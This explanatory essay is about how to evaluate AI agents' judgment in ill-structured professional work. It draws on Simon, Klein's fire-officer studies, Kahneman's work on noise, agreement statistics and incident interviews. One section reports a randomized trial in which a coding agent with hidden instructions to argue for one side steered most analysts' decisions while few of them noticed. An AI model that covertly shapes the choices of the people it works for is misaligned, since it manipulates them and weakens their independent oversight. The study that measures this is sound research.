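# Evaluating the judgment of AI agents in ill-structured professional situations

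## What counts as judgment in an ill-structured situation

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as files, e-mail or software. Some of the tasks that companies give agents have right answers, such as checking whether an invoice adds up. Others put the agent in a situation professionals often face, where the goal is vague, facts are missing and competent colleagues would each do something different. Evaluations of judgment are meant to measure whether an agent acts soundly in such situations. They draw on the psychology of expert decisions as much as on computer science, because the standard for sound action usually comes from experienced people.

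One example shows most of the difficulties. An AI agent runs a company's supplier payments. An hour before a payment deadline, it finds an e-mail giving new bank details for a supplier. The e-mail looks genuine, but the agent cannot reach its manager, and paying late would stop a production line.

### Why the payment is an ill-structured problem

In an ill-structured situation the goal, the options or the test of success does not come ready-made, and whoever is acting has to work it out. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, thought a formal definition impossible. He listed instead what a *well*-structured problem has, and treated ill-structured problems as whatever falls short of the list. Here are his six marks, set against the payment:

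1. A definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it. The agent wants to pay on time and wants not to pay a thief, and nothing in its instructions fixes how much of one to give up for the other.
2. A way to write down the starting point, the goal and every state in between. A ledger has room for "paid" and "unpaid". It has none for "supplier annoyed but willing to ship anyway".
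3. Known moves. Paying the new account, paying the old one and holding the money are the obvious ones. Ringing the supplier on the number in last year's contract is also a move, and so is asking its sales office to ship on a promise. The list has no natural end.
4. A place for any knowledge the solver might pick up. A stray line in an old message about the supplier switching banks could change everything, and no field in the payment system holds it.
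5. An accurate account of what each action will do in the outside world. The agent doesn't know whether the line would really stop, or whether the bank could get the money back.
6. All of this within a practicable amount of computing and searching. The agent has an hour.

Simon argued that even chess does not meet every criterion on this list when the problem is to play a whole game, partly because a real move has consequences the player cannot undo. The consequences of a bank transfer often cannot be undone either.

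The boundary between well-structured and ill-structured situations is vague, and it shifts with the solver's resources. Suppose the company has a rule that someone must confirm changed payment details by phone, on a number already on file, before any payment goes to them. The case is then close to well structured, but it stops being so if nobody answers the phone and only forty minutes remain before the deadline.

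Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. At any given moment the architect works on a well-structured problem, such as designing a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70 degrees. The job as a whole is ill structured because new requirements and alternatives keep turning up, and each one changes what the problem is. Simon pictured a solver that alternates between working on the current problem and noticing something that brings new material to mind, which alters the problem. He saw no reason machines would need a fundamentally new kind of mechanism to do this.

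Herbert Simon thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has structured for the solver. People who write tests do this structuring as part of their work, and in a test of judgment they can easily remove the need for judgment.

### Knowledge, calculation and taste

Judgment means deciding what to do or believe when rules and known facts leave more than one option. It draws on knowledge but is not the same thing. An agent can know that criminals impersonate suppliers, recite the company's payment policy, and still treat a suspicious e-mail as routine.

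Calculation is easier to separate from judgment. Suppose the invoice is for $200,000 and holding the payment would stop the line, at a cost of $50,000. Paying the new account costs nothing extra if the e-mail is genuine. If it is a fraud, paying costs $250,000, because the thief has the money and the real supplier, still unpaid, stops delivering anyway. So paying is cheaper on average whenever the chance of fraud is below 50/250, or 20 percent. A spreadsheet can calculate that threshold, but the agent needs judgment to estimate the chance that this e-mail is a fraud, and to consider actions other than these two, such as a phone call, which costs almost nothing.

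Personal preference is harder to separate from judgment, because it influences the judgments people make. *Noise*, which Sibony and Sunstein wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Some judges are harsher than others, and some vary from day to day, but the largest part of such variation often comes from judges reacting differently to particular kinds of offence or defendant, which reflects their individual values and tastes. People don't mind such differences in a choice of lunch, but in sentencing they expect what getAbstract's summary of the book calls "bounded disagreement", meaning some spread within limits.

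One treasurer might hold a payment because the company can survive a day's stoppage, and another because she hates being blamed. Their actions look identical from outside, which is one reason evaluators ask for the reasoning as well as the decision.

### How experienced people decide at work

For decades, decision researchers mostly worked out the best way to choose among given options and then showed that people don't choose that way. A different programme, naturalistic decision making, developed in the 1980s and held its first conference in 1989 (Klein, 2008). Its founders studied how experienced people decide at work, including nurses, pilots, nuclear plant operators and naval commanders. The US Navy took an interest after 1988, when the crew of its cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down.

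*Professional Judgments and “Naturalistic Decision Making”*, by Ross, Shafer and Klein, lists the conditions that define the field, starting with ill-structured problems. The others are uncertain and changing surroundings, shifting or competing goals, actions that feed back into the situation, time stress and high stakes. The supplier payment involves all of these to some degree.

Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model came out of interviews with fire officers. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, questioned 26 officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 demanding incidents. They marked every point at which an officer could have done something else, and found 156 such decision points. The researchers had guessed that officers under pressure would compare just two options instead of many. They thought this a radical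 guess. It turned out to be too timid:

| What the officer did | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that goes with it | 127 | 81% |
| Deliberately compared options | 18 | 12% |
| Had to construct a new course of action | 11 | 7% |

(The discussion section of the same study gives the number of comparisons as 16.) About 78 percent of the decisions took less than a minute. Officers never chose from a set of options that someone else had supplied.

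In the model that Klein's team built from these accounts, a person notices cues, such as the colour of smoke or the sponginess of a roof underfoot, and matches them to a pattern learned over many earlier incidents. Recognising the pattern gives the person a sense of which further cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic, and what one typically does. Recognition therefore brings a single option to mind. The person imagines carrying it out, a step Klein calls mental simulation. If the action works in the simulation, the person takes it. If it nearly works, the person alters it, and if it fails, the person considers the next most typical action. When events stop matching expectations, the person reassesses the situation.

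One commander reached a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign. He first considered the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front, but imagined moving her into position for it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. A rescue strap had the same problem, and he couldn't find another way to rig it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. He then remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be put on from behind, and ordered it. He decided in less than a minute and never compared two options side by side. The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a ladder crew below. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better. Anyone who scores judgment by results has to decide how to score this rescue, in which the crew caught the woman but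 the belt failed to hold her.

Another officer led his men into a burning house and sprayed water where he thought the fire was centered, but it had little effect. The room grew very hot and strangely quiet, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was actually in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between what he observed and what the pattern had led him to expect.

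The team offered its interview data as a source of hypotheses, which seems right. The officers described their decisions from memory, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives that made a moment count as a decision point. The team did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same moment the same way, and it did not study whether the decisions were correct.

Later evidence supports part of the model. In *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) put head-mounted cameras on 23 British incident commanders at 33 incidents and had them talk through the footage within a day. In 27 of the incidents, the commander's first step after assessing the situation was to act rather than plan, which fits recognition. The evidence for mental simulation was weaker, since the researchers saw little sign of commanders anticipating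 the consequences of their actions. This isn't decisive, because commanders might have imagined the consequences too quickly and silently for it to show on video.

The original study also showed a limit of recognition. Local fire chiefs at a burning oil-pumping station faced a fire unlike any they had seen. They argued over options for days and succeeded largely by calling in consultants who knew such fires. Expert intuition can be trusted only where the work has regular cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them.

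### What follows for testing an agent

In the supplier case, recognizing the possible fraud may be harder than choosing how to respond. A payments clerk who has met this fraud before notices the changed details and looming deadline, suspects impersonation, and calls to check. A clerk who sees only an administrative update never considers whether to check. The e-mail is easy to mistake for a routine update. According to the review *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), people tend to believe incoming messages and give more weight to sources that seem to have authority. Deliberation helps them spot falsehoods. Much of that evidence concerns people judging headlines and statements, so it applies only loosely to invoices and even more loosely to agents.

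Suppose the case were written as a test question: "A supplier's bank details have changed by e-mail and may be fraudulent. Do you (a) pay, (b) hold, (c) telephone the supplier?" The agent no longer has to notice the change or decide what the problem is. It is told that the issue is fraud, when it might have treated the case as a matter of meeting a deadline. It only has to choose among listed options, the one kind of decision that Klein and colleagues never found among the 156 decisions they examined. In a better test, the changed details are in the supplier record and the deadline is in a separate message, and evaluators observe what the agent opens, what it takes the problem to be, and what it does.

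A model of human recognition is relevant to AI agents, though probably not as a template for how they ought to think, since an agent can write out forty options and compare them in seconds and a fire officer can't. Simon's argument was about machines in the first place. Any solver that has a vast store of possibly relevant information, and can work on only a little of it at a time, depends on noticing what matters now. An agent with a mailbox of ten thousand messages is in that position however many options it can compare. Multiple-choice questions are still useful for isolating the choice between options, but they can't support a claim about judgment as a whole.

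### Truth, answer keys and agreement

Whether the new account belongs to the supplier has a ground truth, meaning a fact that a correct answer would match, but what the agent should do in the next hour may not. The evaluator still needs an answer key to score against, whether or not the key reflects a ground truth. Suppose a reference panel of ten treasurers reads the case, and seven would hold the payment and telephone. If the evaluator writes "hold and telephone" into the key, the key records what those seven think. If the other three also had reasons that competent colleagues would accept, then the defensible set, meaning all the answers such professionals would find reasonable, is larger than the key.

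Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. *Signal failure*, Prospect's review of Kahneman's book, raises the question of what the signal is if such variation is noise. If we call the three dissenters noise, that question has a good answer for the bank account but a much less clear one for the action.

The evaluator can at least measure how much the experts agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. If two treasurers answer "pay" or "hold" on the same ten cases and match on eight, their agreement is 80 percent. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues had two of their team code the same three video excerpts and reported more than 95 percent agreement.

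The trouble is luck. If nearly every case calls for "pay", two people who barely read the files will match most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each treasurer said "pay" eight times and "hold" twice, they would be expected to match by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the cases, so their kappa would be (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. An agent that paid everything would match either treasurer 80 percent of the time but have a kappa of 0. If each treasurer had instead said "pay" five times and "hold" five times, the same 80 percent agreement between them would give a kappa of 0.6.

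Kendall's tau measures how closely two raters' rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of options that the raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, one treasurer might rank four actions, best first, as telephone, hold, pay the old account, pay the new account. Another puts "hold" above "telephone" but otherwise agrees. Of the six pairs, five are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and fully reversed ones give −1.

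None of the three measures whether anyone is right. Two treasurers who fall for the same e-mail agree perfectly.

### The parts of an evaluation

To evaluate judgment, evaluators first set the standard by deciding which experts to trust, and on what. They then build cases, often from real incidents collected in interviews, and an answer key, which raises the question of what is true when the experts behind it disagree. They can score the agent by comparing it with a panel or with one particular decision-maker. Long written answers call for a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria, and often for a model judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models. Watching agents at work is a separate task that shows whether they notice a problem, ask about it, or escalate by handing the decision to a person with more authority or information. Some checks need no answer key. Finally,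 evaluators decide how much they can conclude from the results about an agent that will soon be paying real suppliers.

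## When experts' judgment can serve as the standard

An evaluator scoring how an agent handled the supplier's e-mail will usually ask treasurers what they would have done. This only makes sense if treasurers are good at such decisions. Long experience doesn't prove that they are, because thirty years in a job can mostly make someone more confident. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about which kinds of experience produce skill, and the most useful account came from two who had expected to disagree with each other.

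### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Gary Klein had spent his career studying fire officers and other practitioners who decide well without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, a tradition called "heuristics and biases" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). After several years of discussion, they found that they agreed on most of the subject, and they set out their shared views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

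Klein's tradition goes back to studies of chess, in which Adriaan de Groot showed that grandmasters quickly find strong moves that mediocre players often never consider. Kahneman's goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with simple formulas and found that the clinicians did worse. Kahneman read Meehl in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict how he would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but the feeling persisted, and Kahneman named it the illusion of validity.

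The traditions also hold experts to different standards. Klein's colleagues compare a professional with the best people in the same field, while Kahneman's prefer to compare the professional with a statistical model that makes the best use of the same information. A clinician can therefore outperform every novice and still do worse than the model. This difference accounts for some of the disagreement over whether experts have good judgment.

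What they agreed on starts from a definition by Herbert Simon, that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. If that is right, skilled intuition has two requirements:

1. The environment must contain valid cues. Environment validity means how reliably the cues available in a line of work indicate what will happen or what action will succeed. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse. A share price gives no public sign of where it will go next, because traders would already have acted on the sign.
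2. The person must have had an adequate chance to learn the cues, through long practice and feedback that is both quick and unambiguous.

Outcomes can be uncertain even in a high-validity environment. Poker is one such environment, and good players still lose hands because their skill consists of finding favorable bets. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson, in environments that Robin Hogarth calls "wicked". Kahneman and Klein borrow his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and confirmed it by feeling their tongues. His predictions were highly accurate because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

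An expert's confidence cannot substitute for either condition. Kahneman and Klein argue that people have no internal signal that distinguishes a skilled intuition from a bad guess. They feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is scant and repetitive. Experts can be good at noticing when a situation is odd but are much worse at noticing when their own judgment has no basis. Someone assembling a reference panel should therefore not give extra weight to the member who sounds most confident.

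This argument relies on other people's studies, and its reasoning can be circular. Kahneman and Klein infer from Philip Tetlock's research that long-range political forecasting is impossible, because highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. But if poor performance is the evidence that an environment has low validity, then low validity can't also explain the poor performance. Validity needs an independent check, such as testing whether any formula can predict the outcomes from the cues. For many of the situations that agents will meet, nobody has done that check.

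### Fields with good and poor performance

The nearest thing to a test of the two conditions came earlier. James Shanteau reviewed studies of professional performance in 1992 and sorted occupations by whether experience had produced real expertise. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists:

| Experts performed well | Experts performed poorly |
|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Stockbrokers |
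| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |
| Test pilots, chess masters | College admissions officers, personnel selectors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | Court judges |
| Photo interpreters | Intelligence analysts |

Shanteau found that the successful fields tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice and good feedback. He also noted that what their experts judge, such as a pig or a soil sample, does not change while they judge it. Kahneman and Klein did not make this a condition. By contrast, most occupations in the right-hand column involve forecasting what people will do, often years ahead.

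This loosely supports the two conditions. The favorable features tend to occur together, so we can't tell from the lists which of them accounts for good judgment. It is also hard to measure the performance of grain inspectors and court judges on the same scale.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are normally skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Their example closely fits the supplier payment. According to Shanteau, an auditor can be expert at checking what customers owe and much weaker at picking up hints of fraud. A senior auditor might therefore lack the skill to judge whether the agent should have trusted the e-mail, even if she seems ideal for the task.

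### Meehl's case for formulas

Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well clinicians (mostly psychologists) and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success at university or whether a patient would return to hospital. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl partly blamed clinicians' habit of ignoring base rates (how common an outcome is in general) when they discuss an individual case.

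In 2000, William Grove and colleagues collected 136 such comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas were better in 63, the clinicians were better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. The formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts.

An experiment by Lewis Goldberg (1970) suggests why. He had 29 clinicians judge from 11 personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted that clinician's own judgments from the scores, then compared the two on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, even though it used no additional information and reproduced any mistaken weights the clinician gave to the scores. It did better because it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

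Kahneman and Klein accept these results but limit what follows from them. The studies mostly concern noisy, hard-to-predict outcomes, where cues are weak and consistency matters a lot. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians, and nobody found clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula detected. A formula also needs a trusted list of variables, a measurable outcome, a large set of similar cases, and stable conditions, which many jobs don't provide.

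An ill-structured situation lacks most of these almost by definition. No one has a file of ten thousand past cases in which a supplier's bank details changed an hour before a deadline and the manager was out of reach. So evaluators often rely on experts because nothing better exists, which is a weaker reason than evidence that the experts judge well. Where a company has records of which changes to bank details were fraudulent, an evaluator should use them for that part of the case and ask the treasurers about the rest.

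### The case against fireground intuition

Klein's study of fire officers is the best-known evidence for trusting experts, but sceptics have good grounds to question it. His team chose officers whom the profession regarded as experienced, but colleagues may admire an officer for being decisive or lucky. Nobody scored the decisions, and memory is selective. An officer will remember pulling his men out before a floor collapsed, but will probably forget doing so when the building stayed standing.

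Feedback on the fireground is also less informative than it seems. The commander sees what happened to the house but not what would have happened if he had attacked the fire from the other side, so he can keep using a mediocre tactic for his whole career if it works well enough.

Klein's side can answer some of this. The physical cues are real, since heat, smoke and sagging floors have causes, and much of the feedback comes within minutes. Researchers in his tradition also don't take experts' explanations at face value. They ask about particular incidents in detail and infer the cues from what people noticed and did. Their strongest evidence comes from a hospital, where intuition could be checked against blood tests; the fire studies had no such check. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before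 the tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Interviews about specific babies produced a list of signs, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings.

That is evidence that this kind of intuition exists, but weaker evidence that the 26 officers had it at each of their 156 decision points. Klein also accepts that such intuition has a limit. He and Kahneman give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding, a kind of fire that nobody had had a chance to learn from.

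### Noise, and how to measure it

Goldberg's clinicians were less accurate than models of their own judgments because they judged the same case differently at different times. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote their book *Noise* about such unwanted variation. Suppose a claim will eventually cost an insurer $100,000, and four adjusters estimate it at $90,000, $100,000, $120,000 and $130,000. Their errors are −$10,000, $0, +$20,000 and +$30,000.

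- Bias is the average error, which is 10.
- Noise is the standard deviation of the estimates, that is, how widely they scatter around their own average of 110. Its square is (400 + 100 + 100 + 400) / 4 = 250.
- The mean squared error, a standard measure of total inaccuracy, is (100 + 0 + 400 + 900) / 4 = 350.

The three are linked exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here the mean squared error of 350 is the sum of bias² (100) and noise² (250). Because the equation weights the two terms equally, an organisation that cuts noise² by 100 gains as much accuracy as one that removes its bias entirely. Errors from noise don't cancel out when each customer gets only one adjuster, though noise feels harmless because they seem to.

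*Noise* divides the variation among sentencing judges into level noise, which is differences in general harshness or leniency, and pattern noise, which is differences in how judges react to particular cases. The squares of the two add up to the square of the total. In the sentencing study, each kind came to 2.4 years of prison, and the total was 3.4 years. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from one person's changes from day to day. An evaluator can separate it from the rest of pattern noise only by giving people the same case twice.

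Measuring noise doesn't require knowing the right answer. In the book's central example, an insurance company ran a test called a noise audit. Its executives wrote realistic cases, and underwriters, who set premiums, priced them independently. When asked, executives tend to guess that two underwriters' prices for the same case will typically differ by about 10 percent of their average. The median difference was 55 percent, so if one underwriter set a premium of $9,500, another might set $16,700. The company's claims adjusters differed by 43 percent.

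These underwriters were qualified and experienced, and they worked for one firm that treated them as interchangeable. If an evaluator had picked one of them to write the answer key, an agent's score would have depended heavily on which one. The audit can't show which underwriters were right.

Averaging helps with noise and does nothing for bias. The average of *n* independent judgments has noise² divided by *n*, so averaging ten underwriters removes nine-tenths of it. The word "independent" matters a great deal here. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average keeps this share of the original noise²:

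r + (1 − r) / n

If ten experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their judgments leaves 0.55 of a single expert's error variance. Averaging two fully independent experts would leave 0.5, so the panel of ten is slightly worse than two independent experts. Experts can share errors because they trained at the same school, discussed the case beforehand or, more recently, asked the same AI agent.

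All of this arithmetic assumes a true number, which the choice between holding a payment and making it may not have.

### Does a language model meet the conditions?

Having a strong language model set the standard would be cheaper than using treasurers. Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but their conditions can help us think about this proposal. No experiment has settled the question, so what follows is argument.

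Environment validity depends mostly on the work, so it is nearly the same for the agent and the treasurer. But they have access to different cues. The agent can read every message the supplier ever sent, while a treasurer who telephones can hear that the person on the line doesn't know who she is.

The chance to learn is the bigger problem for a language model, which first learns by predicting text. That text contains far more cases than anyone meets in a career, and some of it, such as accident reports and court judgments, includes the outcomes. But experts often can't describe the cues they use. The neonatal nurses relied on signs that were missing from the medical literature at the time. A model trained on that literature could not have learned those signs, and it might have applied the adult signs, a few of which were misleading in newborns.

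Developers then train models on graded tasks. Some grades depend on whether a program passes its tests. This feedback is quick and unambiguous, much as Kahneman and Klein require, and models have become very good at such tasks. But when a reader grades a memo, the model learns what readers approve of. That could be a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense if plausible memos earn high grades whether or not their advice would have worked. Models are seldom trained on the outcomes of real decisions. If the agent holds the payment, people learn only weeks later, perhaps in a bank's fraud department, whether the new account belonged to a thief, and usually nobody uses that finding for training.

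A defender of models could fairly reply that the conditions explain how *intuition* becomes skilled, and that an agent can also look things up and reason at length. Meehl's formulas had no professional experience behind them, though someone had fitted them to outcome data. A model might well be good at a task even if its training gives no obvious reason to expect skill. Finding out requires testing it, and the test needs a standard from somewhere else.

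### When the experts already work with the agent

A treasurer can meet both conditions and still give an answer that doesn't reflect her own judgment. If she works all day with the AI agent being tested, or a closely related one, the answer key may already contain some of that agent's preferences.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), published on October 27, describes a randomized trial of whether experts who work with agents still make the decisions that matter. The full paper is by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether the service raised productivity by about 3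 to 4 percent, and left "productivity" undefined. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the five decisions that each analyst had to make, with two defensible options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time | Comparing levels, with statistical adjustment |
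| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |
| Recommendation | Roll the service out | Discontinue it |

The options could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial. The threshold was 3 to 4 percent, so that was enough to change the advice to the board.

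For each decision and each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its side, without falsifying data, and to concede if the data clearly supported the other option.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean the agent had no influence. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to explain their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

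The agent's direct effect on the recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But its leanings on the earlier steps alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so its result deserves less weight than the 86 percent.

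Some of this influence was easy to exert. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report from a German site on AI, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one in 77 percent of decisions, and many analysts probably had no view yet. Following a suggestion also isn't a mistake when both options are reasonable. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent then disagreed, they switched 60 percent of the time. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, adds that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect.

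The trial has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They told the agent to argue for one side, which an ordinary agent may do less single-mindedly. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. KIberblick notes that nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. But an agent without assigned leanings is not neutral either, since in a side check such an agent picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

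That last figure matters more for panels than the main result. In the trial, coin flips varied the direction of the agent's influence. On a real panel whose members all used one model, everyone would be influenced by much the same preferences. If ten panelists each followed the agent 86 percent of the time on a choice between two options, at least six would side with it in about 99 cases out of 100. An agent scored against the majority would then look almost perfect even if its preferences were random. Real panelists may follow the agent less often, but their agreement would still inflate its score.

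Forbidding AI has a drawback, though. Eleven further analysts did the task without it. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of the analyses without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the coin flips, because 55 percent of eleven is only six people, and 新智元 says the eleven chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, the gap is large, and it would be odd if a good coding agent didn't prevent coding errors, so AI seems to have made the analyses more competent as well as less independent.

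### Good advice, bad advice

The cooperative's analysts faced a problem with no right answer. The danger is easier to measure in work where advice can be plainly wrong. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a method called Joint Activity Testing. It tests people and an AI tool together on cases chosen so that the tool performs well on some, moderately on others and poorly on the rest, and it keeps the results for each group separate instead of averaging them.

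In their largest example, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases, rating from 1 to 10 how worried they were about the patient. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the risk of emergency, with AI notes highlighting parts of the patient's data, or with both the prediction and the notes. They performed well if they worried more about the patients who later had emergencies and less about those who didn't. Where the predictions were most correct, participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI, and where the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 percent worse. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

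The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own. When nurses saw its misleading predictions, they consistently got those cases wrong too. Morey and colleagues conclude that the participants did not reliably recognize when the AI was right. They developed the method and want others to adopt it, and nearly all their participants were students, so the figures are weak evidence of how badly a ward nurse with twenty years of experience would do. However, Morey and colleagues do say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from its mistakes.

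Other findings are mixed. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer aid. But in an experiment described in DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026), an AI diagnosis of urinary infection influenced 372 Danish family doctors less than an equally good rapid test did. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) observed 20 professionals taking a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often worked more slowly to check the agent's output.

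Iqbal's result is probably compatible with the Anthropic trial, where experience gave no reliable protection, though the two seem to conflict. An expert can catch an invalid analysis because it contains an error. When the agent picks one of two sound methods, there is no error to catch, so a careful reviewer will approve the analysis. If so, expertise would protect a panel most on questions with right answers and least on the judgment calls the panel was recruited to make.

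### Recruiting the panel

It is better to recruit experts for a narrow task than for a profession, because professionals can be expert in some parts of their work and not in others. For the supplier case, someone who has handled many changes of bank details and later learned who really sent them is a better candidate than someone chosen for fifteen years' experience as a treasurer. An evaluator can ask how often the person sees such cases, how soon she learns the result, and whether she ever learns it for payments she stopped. If she never finds out that a payment she stopped was legitimate, she may have learned to be too suspicious without seeing any mistakes in her record.

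Before anyone writes an answer key, the panel should go through a small noise audit in which everyone answers the same cases alone and a few cases are repeated later, altered so that they are hard to recognize. If an expert reverses her judgment on half of the repeated cases, her answers are a weak basis for a key, however senior she is.

Experts' independence from the AI agent needs as much care, and asking them whether it influenced them is not a reliable check. Turner draws this lesson from the trial, where few of the analysts swayed by the agent mentioned it. The Transmitter describes a similar result from an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of homes. The prices influenced experienced estate agents' valuations as strongly as students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment.

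Panelists should write down their decisions and reasons before they see any AI output on the case, in a setting where the evaluator can verify this. They should do the same for intermediate choices, such as what the problem is and which facts matter, because those choices strongly influenced the recommendation in the trial. Afterwards they can check their arithmetic with software, and the evaluator can keep both versions. This should preserve most of the protection against plain errors without showing panelists the agent's output before they decide.

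Experts who work with an AI agent may pick up its habits of judgment, which are harder to exclude than its direct advice. A treasurer who has worked with an agent for two years may have learned to assess invoices as it does, and would still do so without it. An evaluator can test for immediate influence by giving a random half of the panel an agent that argues for a known side and measuring how far their answers shift. To look for influence that builds up over years, the evaluator can compare the panel's judgments with decisions people made before their firm adopted agents, where records survive, although the frauds were different then.

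## Turning real incidents into test cases

Once an evaluator has found treasurers worth asking, the treasurers need cases to judge. An invented case contains only what its writer already believes matters. Someone who wrote a test for neonatal nurses from the medical literature would have left out several signs that the good nurses relied on. Researchers who study expertise therefore start from real incidents.

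### Interviewing a person about one incident

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco devised the critical decision method to interview the fire officers they studied. It belongs to cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what people notice, think and decide while they do a job. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, present it as an extension of the critical incident technique.

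The interviewer begins by choosing an incident. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, it should be a real, non-routine event that required expert decisions. Suppose a payments clerk remembers the afternoon she nearly paid a thief. She tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer turns it into a timeline. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US agency for research on health-care quality, recommends including thoughts and perceptions as well as physical events. Hers might look like this:

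| Time | What happened | What she noticed or thought |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | She opened an e-mail with new bank details and filed it | Routine update |
| 2:50 | She typed the new account into the 4:00 payment run | Odd time of year to change banks |
| 3:05 | She rang her manager and got no answer | Worried about the production line |
| 3:20 | She rang the supplier | Didn't trust the number in the e-mail, so used the one in the contract |

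Next the interviewer marks the decision points, where the clerk or a reasonable colleague could have acted differently. The call at 3:20 is an obvious one. Filing the e-mail at 2:10 is also a decision point, although it didn't feel like a decision to the clerk. It may be the more valuable of the two for a test, because a clerk who doesn't have second thoughts about the e-mail won't make the call.

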